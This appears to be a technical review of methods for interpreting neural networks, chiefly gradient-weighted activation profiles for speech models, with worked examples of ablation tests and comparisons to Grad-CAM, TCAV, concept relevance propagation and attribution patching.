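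The same percentile affects phonemes differently. A single outlier among 60 phonemes accounts for only 3.3% of the pairs, so the 96th percentile falls below the outlier's distances and the other phonemes need not merge completely. Results for letters and phonemes at the same percentile are therefore not directly comparable.

The sound of "j" does not seem to explain its isolation, because the corresponding sound, "jh", lies among the fricatives in the same layer's phoneme clustering. To test whether the rarity of "j" is the cause, one could recompute every letter's profile from 160 random frames and see whether "j" still stands out.

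### How much of the receptive field the model uses

Both studies found that the weighted values fall to zero away from the centre in every layer. The researchers infer from this that the model does not use its whole receptive field for most predictions and that a smaller network could do the same job. Krug and Stober also infer from the central peaks in layer 2 that the network relies on the sound itself rather than on neighbouring sounds.

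In the later layers, the values have to fall to zero because of the network's design. The prediction at the centre of a frame can depend on only some of the positions in each layer, and the gradient at all others is exactly zero. In the 2021 letter model, the filter widths give these numbers:

| Layer | Positions that can affect the prediction, out of 103 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 5 | 56 |
| 9 | 32 |
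| 10 and 11 | 1 |

Only the input and the early layers can therefore provide evidence for the claim, and there the alignment creates a peak of its own. Suppose the relevance at each of 103 positions is a random number between 0 and 1, so that no position matters more than another. Alignment moves the largest number to the centre of every frame and fills the gaps at the edges with zeros. Averaging over many frames and rescaling gives the following mask:

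| | Centre | Next to the centre | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relevance after alignment | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Mask | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |

The mask falls to zero at the edges even though the imaginary network uses every position equally. Real gradients vary more smoothly over time, which would turn the sudden drop beside the centre into a gradual slope.

Averaging can also hide context that the network does use. For example, each frame might have a gradient of 1 at its centre and 0.8 at one other position, which varies from frame to frame because people speak at different speeds. If that position is equally likely to be any of the other 102, the average gradient at each of them is about 0.008. The network would appear to ignore the context in the profile, although 44% of its sensitivity in each frame lies outside the centre.

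The conclusion may still be right. The unmasked profiles for "a" and "t" have patterns across the whole frame, so blurred activations do not explain the fading. The real gradients may also fall off more steeply than random ones would. There is some independent support from the two phoneme models, since the shallow one has less than half the receptive field of the deep one but makes slightly fewer errors on test recordings, though both perform poorly. One could test the conclusion directly by replacing the outer parts of each frame with average sound and counting how many predictions change.

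### Whether the mask brought letters and phonemes closer together

Krug, Knaebel and Stober clustered letters and phonemes in 2018, using profiles without a mask. When Krug and Stober repeated the analysis with a mask in 2020, the two clusterings differed less. They think this is most likely because the mask scales down many values that are irrelevant to the prediction.

The network and the recordings were the same in both years, so neither can explain the change. The mask may not be the only cause, because at least one other step was also new.

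| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Averages sorted by size within each channel | Activations aligned at the relevance peak |
| Mask | No | Yes |
| Clustering threshold | One fixed value | Five percentiles, from the 75th to the 95th |

Unlike sorting, alignment keeps the timing of the activity, which alone could change the distances between groups considerably.

The mask could plausibly have this effect because its gradients are always those of the predicted letter, even when the groups are phonemes. If the network labels most frames of the phoneme "s" with the letter "s", the two groups have nearly the same mask, which makes their weighted profiles more alike. The researchers could test this by clustering the aligned profiles from 2020 with and without the mask at the same thresholds. They do not report such a comparison, so their explanation remains a guess.

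### Topographic activation maps

Clustering reduces each profile to its distances from the others. The topographic activation maps mentioned earlier keep the values, normally without a mask. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* describes three steps for drawing a whole layer as a disc, like the maps of the scalp that EEG researchers use:

1. Place units with similar values across the groups close together, using UMAP, a method that projects data with many dimensions onto a plane.
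2. Spread the units evenly over the disc by simulating forces that push close neighbours apart and close gaps.
3. Colour each unit red or blue by its value for one group, and blend the colours in between.

The layout is the same for every group, so a viewer can compare two groups by comparing colours. Krug cautions that spreading the units evenly discards the distances between them, so the maps can show how similar groups are, but not how similar units are.

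This combination was the best of eleven layouts in tests on small digit networks. The tests measured how smooth the maps were and whether they had a few large coloured regions, so they show that the maps are easy to look at, but not whether they are accurate.

An earlier approach built the layout into training by encouraging neighbouring filters to be similar, but it worked less well. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* reports that features remained spread over too many regions and that synthetic inputs for a single region showed no interpretable pattern.

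To test the maps, Krug planted an error in a set of clothing images by relabelling 90% of the T-shirts in the test data as trousers. Krug then mapped correct and wrong predictions separately. The map for wrongly classified "trousers" resembled the one for correctly classified T-shirts, which exposed the error. An ordinary table of labels against predictions would also have pointed to it, since it would show most of the supposed trousers predicted as T-shirts.

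### The FairFace study

Krug's largest application of the maps is a study of faces grouped by race, gender and age. Krug used the object classifier VGG16, whose layers often serve as a starting point for other image systems, and left it unchanged. The photographs came from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced across these three categories, with 500 random images in each group. Krug mapped an early layer (layer 6) and a late one (layer 18), and added groups of randomly chosen faces for comparison.

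| Grouping | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A separate pattern for most categories, with a small overlap between Black and Indian | Black and Indian very similar; East Asian, Southeast Asian and Latino Hispanic also similar |
| Gender | Differences about as strong as between random groups | Clearly stronger differences than between random groups |
| Age | Three clusters: 0 to 2, 10 to 49, and over 50 | Gradual change, strongest for the youngest and oldest |

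Krug interprets the similarities in layer 18 as a racial bias that a system built on the network could adopt. For age, Krug sees no systematic disadvantage for any group but notes that such a system could still learn biased decisions.

The comparison with random groups is useful because any two sets of faces differ a little by chance. But Krug judges the difference mainly by the strength of the colours. The numerical support is a score for the size and compactness of coloured regions, which was generally higher for the real groups. A proper test would shuffle the labels many times and count how often random groups differ as much as the real ones.

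Some of the patterns follow from the baseline. The maps for women and men are almost exact opposites because subtracting the average of two groups always produces opposites, so the second map adds no information. The Middle Eastern and White categories have no clear pattern in layer 18. This surprised Krug, who suggests that the network may represent these faces more individually. A simpler possibility is that their average activations lie close to the average of all seven categories, which would make their maps pale even if the network represents them as consistently as the others.

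Krug notes at the start of the dissertation that a network whose internal activity differs between groups need not discriminate in its output. Skin colour, hair and lighting all change the pixels, so some difference in the early layers is unavoidable. VGG16's logits stand for objects, so a gradient mask would show which channels matter for recognising objects, not whether the differences between groups lead to unequal treatment. To find out whether a hiring or identification system built on VGG16 relies on the racial patterns, an analyst would have to take the gradients from that system's own output.

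## Testing whether the mask finds what the network uses

Any interpretation of a weighted profile assumes that the mask gives high values to the units the network uses. The original studies measured how well the other steps of the method work, but they evaluated the mask only by comparing pictures.

### How the original studies support the mask

Krug's chapter on the method measures how the baseline changes the distances between groups, how often alignment finds the right sound, and how many examples an average needs. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* mentions validating the individual steps in its introduction, but its experiments measure only the alignment and the clusters. Krug and Stober show profiles for "t" with and without the mask side by side. None of these experiments replaces a unit's activation to see whether the output changes.

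The plots are weak evidence that the mask finds what the network uses. In Krug's plots of a small digit network, many units fade to white after masking and the rest stand out more, but multiplying by random numbers between 0 and 1 would also make many units fade. In the speech plots, the mask removes the false patterns caused by padding, but it would do that whatever the network had learned.

Krug uses masked profiles in a test of sample size, which compares the weighted profile of a random subset with that of the full group. This shows how stable the result is, but a mask that consistently picked the wrong units would give equally stable results. In the chapter summary, Krug recommends subtracting a baseline but doesn't say whether to use the mask.

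The closest evidence is the set of ablations by Dhamdhere and colleagues described earlier. They support weighting activations for individual images but do not test a mask that averages gradients separately over a group.

### Units that respond and units that matter

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

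selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. The researchers then set one unit at a time to zero, or one whole feature map in a convolutional network, and measured how much the error on test images rose.

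In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a 50-layer network trained on a much larger image set, removing selective feature maps also did no more damage than removing others.

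An unmasked profile uses the same kind of information as the selectivity score, so these results are a good reason not to treat the profile as a list of important units. But they don't test profiles directly. The score ignores the size of the activations, so a unit with averages of 0.03 and 0.01 gets the same score of 0.5 as a unit with averages of 3 and 1, although its profile would be a hundred times smaller. The damage measure also covers all classes together. If a unit is active for only one of ten classes, setting it to zero can affect only a tenth of the images, even if the unit is essential for that class. A test of group profiles should therefore measure the damage to the group itself.

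Later studies disagreed about whether selective units matter. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes work that confirmed the result for single units but found that selectivity helped when several units were missing at once. It also cites a 2018 study by Ukita, in which removing units that respond to lines of a particular orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. The answer seems to depend on the kind of selectivity and on how many units researchers remove.

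*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) raises a different objection to ablation, that the network was trained with the missing unit present. Leavitt and Morcos instead penalized selectivity during training, which shows whether a network needs to learn selective units at all. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning in the first passes through the training data, so a unit can be useful during training and do little afterwards. Ablation is the right test for a weighted profile because the profile describes the finished network, but the result doesn't explain why the network developed those units.

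### Information that a network contains but does not use

Researchers often test what a layer encodes by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the layer's activations. *Use and usability* (2026) discusses the view that information is in a usable format if a linear classifier can read it. But a network doesn't necessarily use all the information available to it in that format.

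In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) created images in which they controlled which features were useful. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, with 100 versions of every combination. They trained two kinds of image network to name one feature while the other two varied independently of the answer, then froze the networks and trained linear probes for all three features.

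Training made the useful feature easier for probes to read and the useless features harder, though the probes still read the useless ones better than chance. Much of this information was there before training. In one network, a probe could read the colour perfectly from the untrained last convolutional layer. In a second set of images, where small letters formed a larger letter, probes on the same untrained layer identified each letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance. A clear difference between two groups' activations may therefore have nothing to do with what the network has learned.

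When two features predicted the answer equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The less favoured feature was sometimes harder to read from the trained network than from the untrained one, even though it predicted the answer perfectly. In a simpler experiment with strings of ones and zeros, a network relied on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time rather than a difficult one that was right 90% of the time. An analyst who assumes that a network uses the most reliable feature in its data can therefore be wrong.

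Two studies from 2021 also found that detecting a property in a language model's activations with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge pairs of sentences, using data in which a property such as tense never varied and so could not help. Probes could still detect the property afterwards. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a language model's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy in detecting a property did not predict the damage from removing that property.

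These studies show why a mask is needed, but they don't show that a gradient mask solves the problem. Four tests can check whether it does: comparing the damage from ablations, randomising the weights, comparing two halves of the data, and training a network on a feature known to be useless.

### Ranking units and ablating them

The most direct test is to rank the units in several ways, ablate the top units of each ranking and compare the damage:

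1. Choose a middle layer and divide the recordings into two sets with different speakers.
2. Use one set to rank the units for each group by the size of the unmasked profile, by the size of the weighted profile and by the average absolute gradient alone. Add several random rankings. In a convolutional layer, sum the absolute values over all positions to get one score per channel.
3. Use the other set to ablate the top 5, 10 and 20% of each ranking. In a layer with 256 channels, that means 13, 26 and 51 channels.
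4. Measure how far the group's logit falls and how many of its inputs keep their predicted letter.
5. Measure the same things in other groups, to see whether the damage is specific.

Ten random rankings bring the total to 13, and testing each ranking at three sizes makes 39 ablations. Running these on 500 frames of each of 26 letters takes at most 507,000 forward passes through the later layers, which is feasible since the original studies processed about 330,000 frames. Including an equally large sample from other letters doubles the number of passes.

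The important comparison is between the weighted and unmasked profiles. If removing the top channels in the weighted ranking does more damage, the mask adds information about what the network uses. If ranking by the gradient alone does as much damage, the activation profile adds nothing to the prediction, though it may still help to describe the group. Beating the random rankings is weak evidence, because some channels are almost never active and removing them has little or no effect. A stricter control picks random channels with about the same average activation as the top-ranked ones.

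In the four-unit network z = 2h₁ + 0h₂ + h₃ − h₄, suppose group A has average activations of (3, 4, 2, 0) and the baseline is (2, 2, 2, 1). An analyst could replace each activation with its baseline value or with zero, and the choice affects the result.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size in the unmasked profile | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Size in the weighted profile | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
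| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in z when the baseline replaces the unit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in z when zero replaces the unit | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With the baseline as the replacement, the damage is exactly proportional to the weighted profile. With zero, h₃ matters and h₄ does not, because h₄ is already at zero in group A. Ablating the top two units of each ranking gives these results:

| Ranking | Units ablated | Fall with the baseline | Fall with zero |
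|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked profile | h₂ and either h₁ or h₄ | 2 or 1 | 6 or 0 |
| Weighted profile | h₁ and h₄ | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient alone | h₁ and either h₃ or h₄ | 2 or 3 | 8 or 6 |
| Random pair, on average | Any two | 1.5 | 4 |

When the replacement is the baseline, the weighted profile does best, possibly tied with the gradient. When the replacement is zero, the gradient alone does best. The ranking can therefore change on the same network depending on the replacement value, which papers may mention only briefly.

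### Choosing the replacement value

Replacing a unit's activation with its baseline shows how much its deviation from that baseline contributes to the output, while replacing it with zero shows what happens when the unit is switched off. A weighted profile describes deviations from the baseline, so the baseline is the fairer replacement for testing it.

The test also strongly favours the method. In the last hidden layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the units, so replacing a unit with its baseline lowers the logit by the unit's gradient times its deviation from the baseline. The weighted profile multiplies the same two quantities, apart from sign and scale, so it is bound to predict the drop when the smallest gradient is zero. A good result in this layer would be no evidence for the method, because the test can fail only in earlier layers.

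Replacing activations with the baseline can also do more damage than setting them to zero. Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing feature maps with their averages reduced performance considerably more than zeroing them. One possible reason is that many units are inactive on most inputs. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on one input in ten and zero on the rest. Setting it to zero changes its activation on only that one input, but replacing it with its average of 1 changes it on all ten. If 51 channels change in this way at once, the small shifts could add up to a pattern that did not occur in training.

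Another option is to use the activation from a randomly chosen input. Each unit then gets a value it sometimes has, though the combination of values may still be unusual. In the four-unit network, if both groups are equally common, activations from random inputs lower z by (2, 0, 0, 1) on average, the same as the baseline. Using only inputs from group B, whose average activations are (1, 0, 2, 2), doubles this to (4, 0, 0, 2). A result that holds for the baseline, zero and random activations is much more convincing than one that holds for a single replacement.

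The baseline for speech profiles comes from aligned activations, which include the zeros that alignment adds at the edges. The ablation runs on the original frames, so the analyst should compute a separate average from those frames.

It also helps to replace the activation gradually. In the saturated example z = 2 min(h, 2), moving h halfway from 4 to a baseline of 1 leaves z at 4, but moving it all the way lowers z to 2. If a mask predicts the effects of small changes well but those of full replacements badly, the gradient is correct only near the original activation, and integrated gradients may work better.

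### What to measure after an ablation

Ablating several units together can hide their individual effects. Suppose one unit raises the logit by 2 compared with its baseline and another lowers it by 2. Replacing both with their baseline values leaves the logit unchanged. The weighted profile doesn't show this cancellation because the mask uses absolute gradients. To separate units that support the prediction from units that oppose it, the analyst can multiply each input's deviation from the baseline by its signed gradient, average the results and group the units by sign. The analyst then ablates each group separately.

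These averages also provide another ranking, which includes the covariance between gradients and activations. If this ranking predicts the damage clearly better than the weighted profile does, the covariance matters in that layer.

Overfitting can affect how much damage ablation does. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on partly shuffled labels, which forced them to memorise, and found that these networks lost accuracy faster as units were removed. Among 200 networks they trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The speech models memorised much of their training data, so they may depend more on individual channels than a good speech recogniser would. But they also use batch normalisation, which made networks more robust to ablation in the same study. Reporting results separately for training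 and test recordings would show whether most of the damage occurs on memorised sentences.

### Units that cancel noise

Like the unit that responds to any voice, a unit that only cancels noise can be essential and still have a value of zero in a weighted profile. Suppose that h₁ responds to a speech sound and to background noise, while h₂ responds only to the noise:

h₁ = s + n

h₂ = n

z = h₁ − h₂ = s

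The signal s is 2 for "a" and 0 for "b", and the noise n is either 0 or 4, equally often for both letters. The network answers "a" if z is greater than 1, so it is always right. A third unit has no effect on z.

The average of h₂ is 2 for both letters. Its baseline is therefore also 2, and its profile is zero. The average of h₁ is 4 for "a" and 2 for "b", so its profile for "a" is +1. The mask is (1, 1, 0), but the weighted profile is (+1, 0, 0), which makes h₂ look as unimportant as the third unit. Ablating h₂ shows the mistake:

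| | z for a quiet "a" | z for a loud "a" | z for a quiet "b" | z for a loud "b" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| h₂ replaced by its baseline of 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| h₂ replaced by zero | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 of 4 |

With the baseline as the replacement, accuracy drops to chance, but the average logit for "a" stays at 2, so a test that measured only the average logit would miss the damage. With zero as the replacement, the logit for "a" rises and every "a" is still correct, so the damage appears only in the other group. The test should therefore measure both accuracy and the logit, in more than one group.

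Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for models that read brain recordings. Such a model can give a large weight to an electrode that picks up none of the signal, because the electrode helps to subtract noise. They warned researchers not to assume that a large weight marks a source of the signal. With profiles, the analyst may instead overlook a unit that cancels noise. The mask does contain the missing information, since h₂ has a mask value of 1. If noise-cancelling units are common in a layer, ranking by the gradient alone should reduce accuracy more than ranking by the weighted profile.

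With the same network, grouping the recordings by noise produces the opposite error. For the loud recordings, the average activations of h₁ and h₂ are 5 and 4, their baselines are 3 and 2, and the weighted profile is (+2, +2, 0). This profile suggests that the network uses the noise through both units, but z does not depend on it. Multiplying by signed gradients would give +2 and −2, which cancel, but the mask takes absolute values and so loses the minus sign.

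When a group is based on a property other than the network's answer, such as a speaker's gender or accent, a high weighted value does not show that the property affects the output. Testing that requires changing the property in the input, for example by adding noise to the same recording, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Redundancy and compensation

Ablation can also miss important units if others do the same job. Suppose z = min(h₁ + h₂, 4) and both units are at 4. Removing either one leaves z at 4, but removing both lowers it to 0. The gradient of z with respect to each unit is also zero, because their sum is above the limit of 4. Single-unit ablation and the mask would therefore both wrongly indicate that neither unit matters.

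This makes agreement between gradients and single-unit ablations weaker evidence than it seems. *Selectivity considered harmful* also warns that redundancy can make single-unit results misleading. Removing several units at once helps only if the ranking puts the redundant units near the top, and a mask value of zero puts them at the bottom. The analyst can detect this by keeping the top 20% of units and ablating the rest. If the prediction fails, the top 20% is missing something the network needs.

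Some training methods may encourage redundancy. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training, which has less effect on a network that stores the same information in several places. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost little training accuracy until the share of missing units exceeded the share switched off in training. With a dropout rate of 20%, ablating the top 5 or 10% of units might therefore barely reduce accuracy, even if the ranking is good.

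Compensation is a related problem, in which later units change their activity when an earlier one is missing. For example, let z = h₁ + k, where k = max(3 − h₁, 0) is a unit in a later layer. If h₁ is 4, then k is 0 and z is 4. Setting h₁ to zero raises k to 3, so z falls by only 1. The gradient of z with respect to h₁ is 1 when h₁ is 4, so the fall estimated from the gradient is 4.

Which number to use depends on the question. The fall of 1 is the effect of removing h₁ from the network as it is. The 4 points are h₁'s direct contribution, which can be measured by repeating the ablation with k fixed at its original value. The difference of 3 is the compensation. The weights don't change in either ablation. Retraining the network afterward would let it adapt much further, but the result would then describe a different network.

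### Randomised weights and two halves of the data

The published tests described earlier show that plain gradients depend on a network's weights. An analyst should still repeat the test on the layer and network under study, because the mask adds averaging and rescaling. To do this, the analyst keeps the groups fixed, randomises the layers above the chosen one and recomputes the mask.

It is important to compare the masks and not just the weighted profiles. Suppose the output weights of the four-unit network change from (2, 0, 1, −1) to (−1, 2, 0, 1):

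| | Trained weights | Random weights | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation profile of group A | (+1, +2, 0, −1) | (+1, +2, 0, −1) | 1 |
| Mask | (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1, 0, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| Weighted profile | (+1, 0, 0, −0.5) | (+0.5, +2, 0, −0.5) | 0.25 |

The masks are quite different, but the weighted profiles still resemble each other slightly because they share activations, so a random mask could look convincing in a picture. Shuffling the trained mask among the units is an even simpler control, since it keeps the mask's values but assigns them to the wrong units. If the shuffled mask predicts ablation damage as well as the real one, the mask contains no useful information about individual units.

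The next test checks whether the mask is stable. The analyst divides the recordings into two halves, computes a mask for each and compares the masks. The halves should have different speakers and, as far as possible, different sentences. In TIMIT, this means leaving out the two sentences that every speaker read. Randomly dividing the frames would make the test too easy, because neighbouring frames overlap.

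If each half selects its top 26 of 256 channels, chance gives an average overlap of 26 × 26 / 256, or about 2.6 channels. An overlap of 20 would show that the ranking is stable. But a channel that influences every letter would be at the top of every mask, so a stable mask isn't necessarily specific to its group. If the masks are specific, the two halves' masks for "s" should also resemble each other more than the masks for "s" and "z" from the same half.

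A result that is stable within one network may not recur in another training run. Hermann and Lampinen measured how similarly two networks represent the same images. The average correlation was 0.624 for two networks trained to name shapes and 0.408 for two trained to name textures, compared with 0.619 for two untrained networks. Claims about how a type of network works, rather than one trained copy, should therefore rest on several training runs.

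### A network with a known useless feature

The remaining test creates a case in which the analyst knows that one feature is useless. Hermann and Lampinen's images suit this well. A network learns to name shapes while the colours vary at random, and a second network learns to name colours from the same images. The test then has four steps:

1. Train a probe to confirm that the layer of the shape network still encodes colour.
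2. Change the colour of each image and check that the network's answers stay the same.
3. Find the units that respond mainly to colour and those that respond mainly to shape.
4. Compare the average gradients of the two sets of units.

The colour units should have lower gradients than the shape units in the shape network, and higher gradients in the colour network. Testing both networks helps detect a mask that favours one kind of unit for unrelated reasons, such as the scale of its activations.

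The second step is necessary because a network trained on data with random colours may still have learned an accidental connection between colour and the answer. Similarly, if two features both predict the answer, an analyst shouldn't assume which one the network uses. Hermann and Lampinen measured which one their network used in their experiment with ones and zeros by testing it on data in which only one of the features still predicted the answer.

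The fourth step uses the average gradients before rescaling, because rescaling gives every mask a maximum of 1 even if all gradients in the layer are tiny. For the same reason, weighted profiles of colour groups in the shape network will still contain some high values, so they cannot show by themselves that the network ignores colour.

Speech researchers could run a similar test by adding a quiet hum to a random half of the training recordings. The hum is unrelated to the words, but the network may need to detect it to subtract it, as with h₂ in the noise example. A high gradient for a hum unit would then be correct. The test therefore also needs ablations, because the network can depend on units that respond to a feature even when that feature doesn't help predict the answer.

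## Choosing between weighted profiles and related methods

A weighted profile averages activations and gradients separately over a group, then multiplies the two averages. Several other methods combine activations with relevance, but they multiply before averaging, average over something other than a group, or use relevance only to choose examples. These differences determine which questions each method can be used to answer.

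### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 to show which parts of an image support a class. The method takes the channels of a late convolutional layer and gives each channel k a weight, which is its average gradient over all P positions:

αₖ = (1/P) × Σ ∂z/∂hₖ(p), summed over all positions p

It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and replaces negative totals with zero:

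map(p) = max(0, Σ αₖ × hₖ(p)), summed over all channels k

A Grad-CAM map shows where the evidence for a class is in one input, but it merges all the channels. A weighted profile covers a group of inputs and keeps the channels separate, so it shows which channels respond and seem to matter. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* argues that methods for single examples make it hard to assess a model comprehensively. An analyst could average Grad-CAM maps over many aligned inputs, but the average still wouldn't show which channels produced it.

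Grad-CAM has its own version of the covariance problem because it averages each channel's gradients over positions before multiplying by the activations. Suppose a channel has activations of 4 and 0 at two positions and gradients of 0 and 2. Its weight is the mean gradient, 1, so the channel adds 4 to the map at the first position, even though the gradient there is 0.

Grad-CAM would produce a misleading map for the letter model. The prediction at the centre of a frame depends on only one of the 103 positions in the last hidden layer, but Grad-CAM would spread that position's gradient over all of them. Because the output layer applies the same weights at every moment, the map would follow the letter's logit over time and highlight every moment at which the model favours that letter, including moments that cannot affect the prediction. A weighted profile is correct here because it keeps a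 separate gradient for each position.

### TCAV

Kim and colleagues published TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) in 2018. It measures whether a class depends on a concept that the analyst defines by examples, such as stripes for the class "zebra":

1. Collect inputs that show the concept and random inputs for comparison.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets using one layer's activations. The direction v in which the classifier's score rises fastest represents the concept.
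3. For each input of the class, multiply the gradient of the class's logit by v, unit by unit, and add up the products. The sum is the rate at which the logit changes when the activations move along v.
4. Report the share of inputs for which this sum is positive.

Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random inputs to check that the score differs from chance.

TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a property instead of scoring individual units, as a weighted profile does. TCAV also keeps the signs of the gradients, so opposing effects can cancel. In the earlier example of a network that subtracts noise, z = h₁ − h₂, both units respond to noise, and the weighted profile for loud recordings wrongly suggests that the output depends on it. The average activations of quiet recordings differ from those of loud ones by (−4, −4). Moving in that direction changes z at a rate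 of −4 + 4 = 0, which correctly shows that the output does not depend on noise.

However, a classifier may find a different direction, because it can recognise quiet recordings perfectly from h₂ alone. This gives the direction (0, −1) and a rate of +1 for every recording, so the TCAV score is 100%, as if quietness always raised the logit. The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes, so the analyst should compare the classifier's direction with the difference in averages.

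The score also does not reflect the size of the effect, because a rate of 0.001 counts as much as a rate of 10. It covers only the concepts the analyst has thought of and collected examples for. A weighted profile needs a label for each group but no further examples, and it can reveal relevant units that nobody expected.

An activation profile can also serve as the concept direction. In the four-unit network z = 2h₁ + 0h₂ + h₃ − h₄, group A's activation profile is (+1, +2, 0, −1) and the gradients are (2, 0, 1, −1). The logit's rate of change along the profile is therefore 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 3 for every input, so moving towards the group's typical activity raises the logit. Using the profile this way takes no extra training, and computing the rate for each input shows whether the result holds for the whole group or only on average.

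### Concept relevance propagation

Neither a weighted profile nor TCAV shows what an unfamiliar channel detects. Researchers usually find out by looking at the images that activate the channel most. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the images in which the channel is most relevant to the prediction.

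Their method extends layer-wise relevance propagation. It passes relevance back from a logit, sets the relevance of all but the chosen channels to zero at one layer, and continues back to the image. The result is a heat map of what those channels contributed. They use these maps to crop the example images to the parts that mattered.

Choosing example images by activation and choosing them by relevance can give different results. In one case, the network VGG-16 classified a photograph of a safe that had a watermark across the middle. Six channels in a late layer were the most relevant in the area of the watermark. The images that activated these channels most suggest that they detect white strokes. The images in which they were most relevant suggest, more specifically, the white strokes of written characters. Achtibat and colleagues then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after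 another. They concluded that the watermark had helped the prediction but that the network could recognise the safe without it.

One of these channels, number 361, was also relevant for whistles, mops, screws and can openers, because many of the training images for those classes have similar watermarks. But the network also used the channel to recognise whiskers in images of pumas and the webs in images of spider webs. Deleting it would therefore reduce the network's reliance on watermarks but also damage its legitimate recognition of other classes.

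A weighted profile could show that channel 361 stands out for both safes and pumas, but not that it detects a watermark in one group and whiskers in the other. Example images help to explain what a channel detects, but they are its top-ranked images, usually only eight in published sets. They show the channel's strongest use, which may be rare. If only a few photographs of safes had a watermark, those photographs would dominate the examples for channel 361 but hardly affect the group average, which shows how typical the channel's activity is.

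A second case concerns four channels that all respond to buttons or keys. For an image of a remote control, they were active in similar places, but their relevance differed:

| Channel | What its examples show | Relevance for "remote control" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons | Positive |
| 357 | Computer keyboards | Negative |
| 446 | A mixture of round and angular buttons | About zero |

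For an image of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. Channel 446 mattered for typewriter keyboards. If these images were typical of their groups, a gradient mask would probably scale down channel 446 for remote controls, as intended. But because the mask takes absolute values, it would treat channel 357 much like channels 7 and 94, and a reader would not know that channel 357 is evidence against a remote control.

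Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people understand the explanations. They trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw an explanation of a prediction and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
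| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better, yet reported the highest confidence, about 77%. This is a good reason not to judge a method by how convincing its pictures look. But the participants knew which flaw to look for, so the study doesn't show that the examples would help someone discover an unknown flaw.

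Choosing examples by relevance could be especially useful for speech. People can't easily interpret a heat map of a spectrogram, but they can listen to the recordings in which a channel mattered most. The relevance scores would still have the faults of the propagation rule used to compute them.

### Prototypes within a class

Averages also hide differences between the members of a group. Dreyer and colleagues address this with prototypical concept-based explanations. For each input of a class, they record the relevance of every channel in a layer. They cluster the class's inputs by these values and use the inputs closest to the cluster centres as prototypes.

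Suppose the network depends on one channel for half the inputs in a class, with relevance values of (4, 0), and on another channel for the other half, with values of (0, 4). The average is (2, 2), which describes none of the inputs. Clustering recovers the two ways the network reaches its answer. It can also flag a new input whose relevance values are far from every cluster's prototype, which a group average can't do reliably if the group is mixed.

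This method seems well suited to the letter "a" in the speech models, whose profile mostly shows the vowel of "cat" and obscures that of "father". If the network uses different channels for the two vowels, clustering the relevance values could separate them without phoneme labels. But the clusters might also reflect differences between speakers or alignment errors, so someone would have to listen to the prototypes to check. The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters. Finally, a cluster describes one class by itself, whereas a profile shows how a group differs from the baseline.

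### Attribution patching

Nanda described attribution patching in 2023. It is the gradient method that Jafari and colleagues compared with layer-wise relevance propagation on pairs of prompts. Copying activations from one prompt into the other takes a separate run for every unit, whereas attribution patching estimates all the effects from a gradient:

effect = (1/N) × Σ (h(x′) − h(x)) × g(x), summed over N pairs

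Here x is the first prompt in a pair, x′ is the second, and g is the gradient of the chosen output, which is often the difference between two logits.

The method multiplies within each pair and only then averages, so it keeps the covariance that a weighted profile loses. The two methods are otherwise closely related. In the four-unit network, take an input from group A with activations (3, 4, 2, 0) and one from group B with activations (1, 0, 2, 2):

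| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in activation from A to B | −2 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Estimated effect on z | −4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Weighted profile of group A | +1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

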